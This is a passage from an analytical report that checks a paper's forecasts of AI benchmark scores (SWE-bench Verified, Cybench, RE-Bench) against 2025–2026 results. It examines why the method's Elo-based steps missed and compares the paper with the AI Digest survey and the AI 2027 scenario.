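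Epoch AI gives the result as 1.13, the figure used to settle the survey question. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card gives a lower average, 1.04, for Gemini 3 Pro, and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a mode that reasons for longer. The November report charted the scores task by task, so the survey's organisers probably estimated the 1.13 from that chart, as they had done earlier with a METR result. Google DeepMind's 1.04 seems the safer figure. It is 0.31 above the forecast, compared with 0.40 for Epoch AI's figure.

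Most of Gemini 3 Pro's progress came from two tasks. Google DeepMind found that it scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Scaling Law Experiment and on the script-speeding task, and about the same on the other three. An average over five tasks is sensitive to jumps like these. However, Gemini 3 Pro may not have been the best model of 2025, since Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

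### How much of the RE-Bench miss is real?

The two tasks that Google DeepMind didn't run could account for almost all of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's score and the forecast. If the model had scored 0 on both, its average would fall from 1.04 over five tasks to 0.74 over seven, almost exactly the forecast. Epoch AI's 1.13 would fall to 0.81. Zeros are unlikely, because they would mean that 16 attempts hadn't improved on the starting code at all.

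The number of attempts also affects scores. In the METR data that Pimpale and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51, while the best of 128 short runs scored 0.61. If Google DeepMind's best-of-16 design raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by the same 0.10, a score comparable to the paper's data would be about 0.94. If it raised the score by the same proportion, about a fifth, the comparable score would be 0.87. Applying the same two corrections to 1.13 gives 1.03 and 0.94. All four results are still above 0.73, by 0.14 to 0.30.

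The difference in how attempts were used probably explains a quarter to a half of the forecast error. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on one model and on two measurements that may have differed in other ways. Pimpale and colleagues did not know the details of the scaffold behind METR's scores, which makes it hard for anyone to repeat the measurement with a newer model.

AI Digest cites a spring 2025 METR test in which OpenAI's o4-mini, with 32 hours in total for each task, did better than the median human expert. This makes fast progress in early 2025 more believable, because the result comes from the benchmark's creators rather than a company testing its own model. It doesn't settle the matter, because the test also covered five tasks and was closer in design to Google DeepMind's test than to the tests behind the forecast.

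The evidence suggests that the forecast of 0.73 was too low, though it is unclear by how much. Scores on the two omitted tasks would have to be very poor to cancel the miss on their own, but moderately poor scores could be enough if the repeated attempts had also raised the average.

The paper's central forecast was that agents would reach a score of 1.0 in December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score 13 months early on the five tasks Google DeepMind used. To average 1.0 over all seven tasks, it would have needed about 0.9 on each of the two omitted ones, which is far from certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed only about 0.33 on each, so agents had very likely passed the threshold by February 2026, at least when they could make repeated attempts.

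Both dates are inside the 95% interval, but that interval spans nearly eight years and starts only six months after the paper came out, so the actual date could easily fall inside it. The RE-Bench forecast therefore gets much less credit for containing the actual date than the SWE-bench Verified forecast, whose interval spans less than two years.

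## Which steps of the method failed, and how other forecasters did

Each forecast used a straight line to predict Elo chat ratings from the date, then an S-curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo. The S-curve caused most of the error for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified, because models became much better at fixing software in 2025 than their chat ratings implied. The straight line was probably also too shallow, since the best chat ratings seem to have risen faster than forecast.

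### From date to Elo

The line put the best model of January 2026 at 1401, 66 points above o1's 1335. LMArena (called Arena since 2026) later changed how it computes ratings, so newer ratings can't be compared directly with these, and the gap between two models' ratings is a safer measure.

The most important change was style control. Long, neatly formatted answers win votes, so Arena added length and formatting to its rating formula to separate their effect from that of the content. When Arena first tried this in 2024, GPT-4o mini dropped below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The paper's data still has GPT-4o mini above the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those ratings apparently didn't use style control. Style control seems to have been the default for chat by August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced an exception for the search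 leaderboard.

The changelog lists several smaller changes. In July 2025 the site began discarding most repeats of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and it gave more weight to matchups that users rarely saw. In September it started filtering out users with anomalous voting patterns. It introduced a new data pipeline on 13 January 2026, which barely changed the rankings.

Gemini 3 Pro led the chat leaderboard in early 2026 with a rating of 1489, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026). In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed o1 in joint 29th place but gave ratings only for the top ten, the lowest of which was 1434. o1's rating was therefore at most 1434, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at least 55 points ahead, and probably much more.

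A later table gives a rough estimate of o1's rating. In November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked o1 168th out of 427 models. The model that had been rated 1434 a year earlier was 114th, and a small model rated 1305 seems to have been 294th. If ratings fall evenly between those two places, o1's rating was about 1395 and Gemini 3 Pro led it by about 94 points, 28 more than the line predicted. This estimate could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

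The next table shows how much of each miss those 28 points could explain. The slopes of the curves are inferred from the paper's published scores and dates.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Published | With 28 more Elo points | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agents | 54% | 63% | 74–77% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 92% | 81–82% |
| Cybench, simple agents | 55% | 67% | 82% |
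| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 78% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.04 |

The correction removes between a third and three quarters of the error from the four forecasts that were too low. It makes the forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified agents worse, which suggests that this forecast came close partly because an Elo estimate that was too low offset a curve that was too steep. However, if o1's rating was 20 points higher than estimated, the line was only 8 points off and the first step was nearly right.

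Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, also suggests that progress sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, a rise of about 15 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the slow first year may be partly noise. Still, the scores match Pimpale and colleagues' warning that reasoning models could improve faster than a trend fitted to older models would predict.

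### From Elo to score

Claude Sonnet 4's result is the clearest evidence against the second step, and it doesn't depend on the estimate of o1's rating. In October 2025 Sonnet 4 was 39th on LMArena's chat leaderboard, ten places below o1. The paper's curve always gives a lower-rated model a lower score, so Sonnet 4 should have solved at most 33%, the curve's score for o1, but it solved 65% in mini-SWE-agent.

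Style control is unlikely to explain this, because in 2024 it moved Claude models up rather than down. The looser step limit explains some of it, since Sonnet 4 kept solving issues well after the 50 messages the paper allowed.

The estimate of 1395 for o1 lets us calculate what the curve would have predicted for three other models. Their actual scores come from Vals AI, which also used mini-SWE-agent.

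| Model | Chat rating | Points above o1 | Score on the paper's curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1437 | 42 | 46% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1468 | 73 | 57% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1489 | 94 | 63% | 76.4% |

The curve is too low by 13 to 23 percentage points, even though these calculations use the models' later ratings instead of the paper's trend line. Step limits can't explain much of GPT-5's gap, because GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps. A model would have needed an Elo of about 1468 for the curve to predict 74%, the best score on the bash-only leaderboard in January 2026. That is 133 Elo points above o1, twice the rise that the trend line predicted.

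Even in the paper's own data, models with almost identical Elo ratings could perform very differently. GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rated 1285 and 1284, but solved 21% and 33% of the issues. A larger gap appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 are rated 1503 and 1504 in Arena's November table, but Vals AI measured 78.2% for the first and 95.0% for the second. On the paper's curve, a one-point difference in Elo changes the predicted score by at most a third of a percentage point.

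Ratings with style control might have worked better. The table below compares the models' SWE-bench Verified scores from the paper with their ranks on LMArena's October 2025 leaderboard.

| Model | Place with style control | SWE-bench Verified, paper's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 56 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 72 | 27% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 77 | 21% |
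| o1-mini | 77 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 102 | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 105 | 17% |

The order is the same in both columns except for GPT-4 Turbo. The site had offered style-controlled ratings since 2024, and a curve fitted to them would probably have had less scatter. But the curve would still have failed for Sonnet 4, which was rated below o1 even with style control.

### Why agents improved faster than chat ratings

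For much of 2025, chat ratings hardly moved while agents kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, and in October its rating was 1441, only ten points below the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over roughly the same period, the best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 77.2%.

One likely reason is that chat votes are a poor measure of agent skill. Someone comparing two answers on a website usually can't see whether a model would notice a failing test and try another fix. The ranking can also change a lot when people vote on working software. In October 2025, GPT-5 was 74 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena's web development leaderboard but 14 points behind it in chat. The web development votes aren't a reliable guide to software repair either, since they put Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026, Arena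 launched a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signals from real sessions, such as retries and users' disapproval.

This explains why Elo was a noisy predictor, but not why the errors for the 2025 models were all in the same direction. Noise alone would put some scores above the curve and some below it, so something must also have raised agent skill relative to chat ratings.

Longer reasoning before answering is one possible explanation for the change. It probably helps more with a difficult bug than with an everyday question, so it could raise benchmark scores more than ratings. But o1 already reasoned at length, and it solved about half as many issues as Sonnet 4. The kind of reasoning o1 used is therefore not enough to explain the change, although later models may have used it better, and longer agent runs are also a form of extra computation.

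Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model attempts a task with tools and is rewarded if it succeeds, for example if its code passes the tests. This training should improve the skills that SWE-bench Verified measures without making chat answers much more appealing. The explanation fits the results for Sonnet 4 and Fable 5 well, but the evidence is indirect, because ratings and scores don't show how developers trained their models.

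The SWE-bench Verified results also can't distinguish general training on agent tasks from work aimed at this benchmark or from leaked solutions, because all three would raise scores without raising chat ratings. The gains on Cybench make an explanation specific only to SWE-bench less plausible, but the second step may have failed on Cybench mainly because the paper's starting scores were low. Starting from other testers' scores of 35% and 45% and adding the extra 28 Elo points gives 82% to 85%, close to the actual 82%.

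Pimpale and colleagues published the code for their scaffold, so it would be easy to run a few 2025 models with the original tools and the 50-message cap. This would show how much of the forecast error came from the models and how much from better scaffolds and looser limits.

More fundamentally, the method reduces a model's abilities to one number. Pimpale and colleagues built on research by Ruan and colleagues, who had used the first three principal components of benchmark scores, but kept only the first (PC-1). If skill at long tasks varies partly independently of general ability, no single measure can capture both, so switching from Elo to PC-1 might not have fixed the forecasts.

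Small tests of agent skill might make a better middle step than Elo. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes an agent only about ten steps. The resulting predictions had large error bars, and, as with Elo, a strong correlation among today's models may not hold for next year's.

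### Why the backtest looked better

The five forecasts for January 2026 had an RMSE of about 0.19, twice the method's 0.095 in the backtest. (This counts the RE-Bench error as a share of the assumed maximum of 1.67.) Four of the five errors were in the same direction, but the errors were not independent, because all the forecasts used the same line from date to Elo. If that line was too shallow, it lowered all five forecasts.

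In the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues also checked the second step separately by predicting scores from models' known Elo ratings. The RMSE was 0.080, compared with 0.068 for PC-1 and 0.146 for release date alone. Elo therefore looked like a good measure of general ability, but all six benchmarks tested text answers, which chat voters also judge, and none involved agents.

The test windows were also too short to reveal an error in the trend line's slope. In two months, the line rises by about 13 Elo points, which changes the predicted SWE-bench Verified score for simple agents by at most four percentage points, so even a forecast of no progress would look fairly accurate. A slope error becomes visible only over a longer period, and by January 2026 the forecasts were extrapolating more than a year beyond o1, the newest model on the frontier line.

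The check of the full method also had very few data points, because it skipped any test window without a frontier model. The RMSE of 0.095 was therefore a reasonable estimate of the error in predicting exam-style scores a few months ahead, but not in predicting agents' scores a year ahead.

### How people's forecasts compared

The AI Digest survey, which had 421 respondents, asked what the best score on each of the same three benchmarks would be by the end of 2025. It closed on 20 January 2025, a month before the paper came out. Because the survey asked about best scores, the paper's high-elicitation forecasts are the closest match, but the paper has only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench.

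| Benchmark | Survey median | Paper | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.04–1.13 |

The formula and the median respondent made almost the same errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The respondents did much better on RE-Bench, but their question was easier. AI Digest gave them a starting score that came from repeated attempts, as did Google DeepMind's year-end result, whereas the paper's forecast started from lower scores.

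The respondents also had different information, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally higher. Some of the lower SWE-bench Verified forecasts seem to have started from 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, because the organisers didn't update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened.

Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. Others expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate from existing trends. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that companies were optimising their models for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly correct and was puzzled that the score wasn't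 nearer 90%.

The respondents were not typical of the public, since nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate overall.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. A week after Cotra's forecast, o3 raised the best score on it from about 2% to 24%.

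*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was further off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and no model passed 85% until April 2026. The high-elicitation curve in Pimpale's paper implies about 76% for mid-2025, which is much closer, even though the paper used older data.

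Part of the scenario's error may come from its starting point of 72%, which was probably OpenAI's figure for o3. AI Digest refused to count that figure because it was the best of five attempts. A rise to 85% within months would have looked much less likely from 62.3%, the best single-attempt score in early 2025.

The AI Futures Project estimated that progress across all its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower measures. METR tracks the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that AI models can complete 80% of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace the project's corrected model had predicted.
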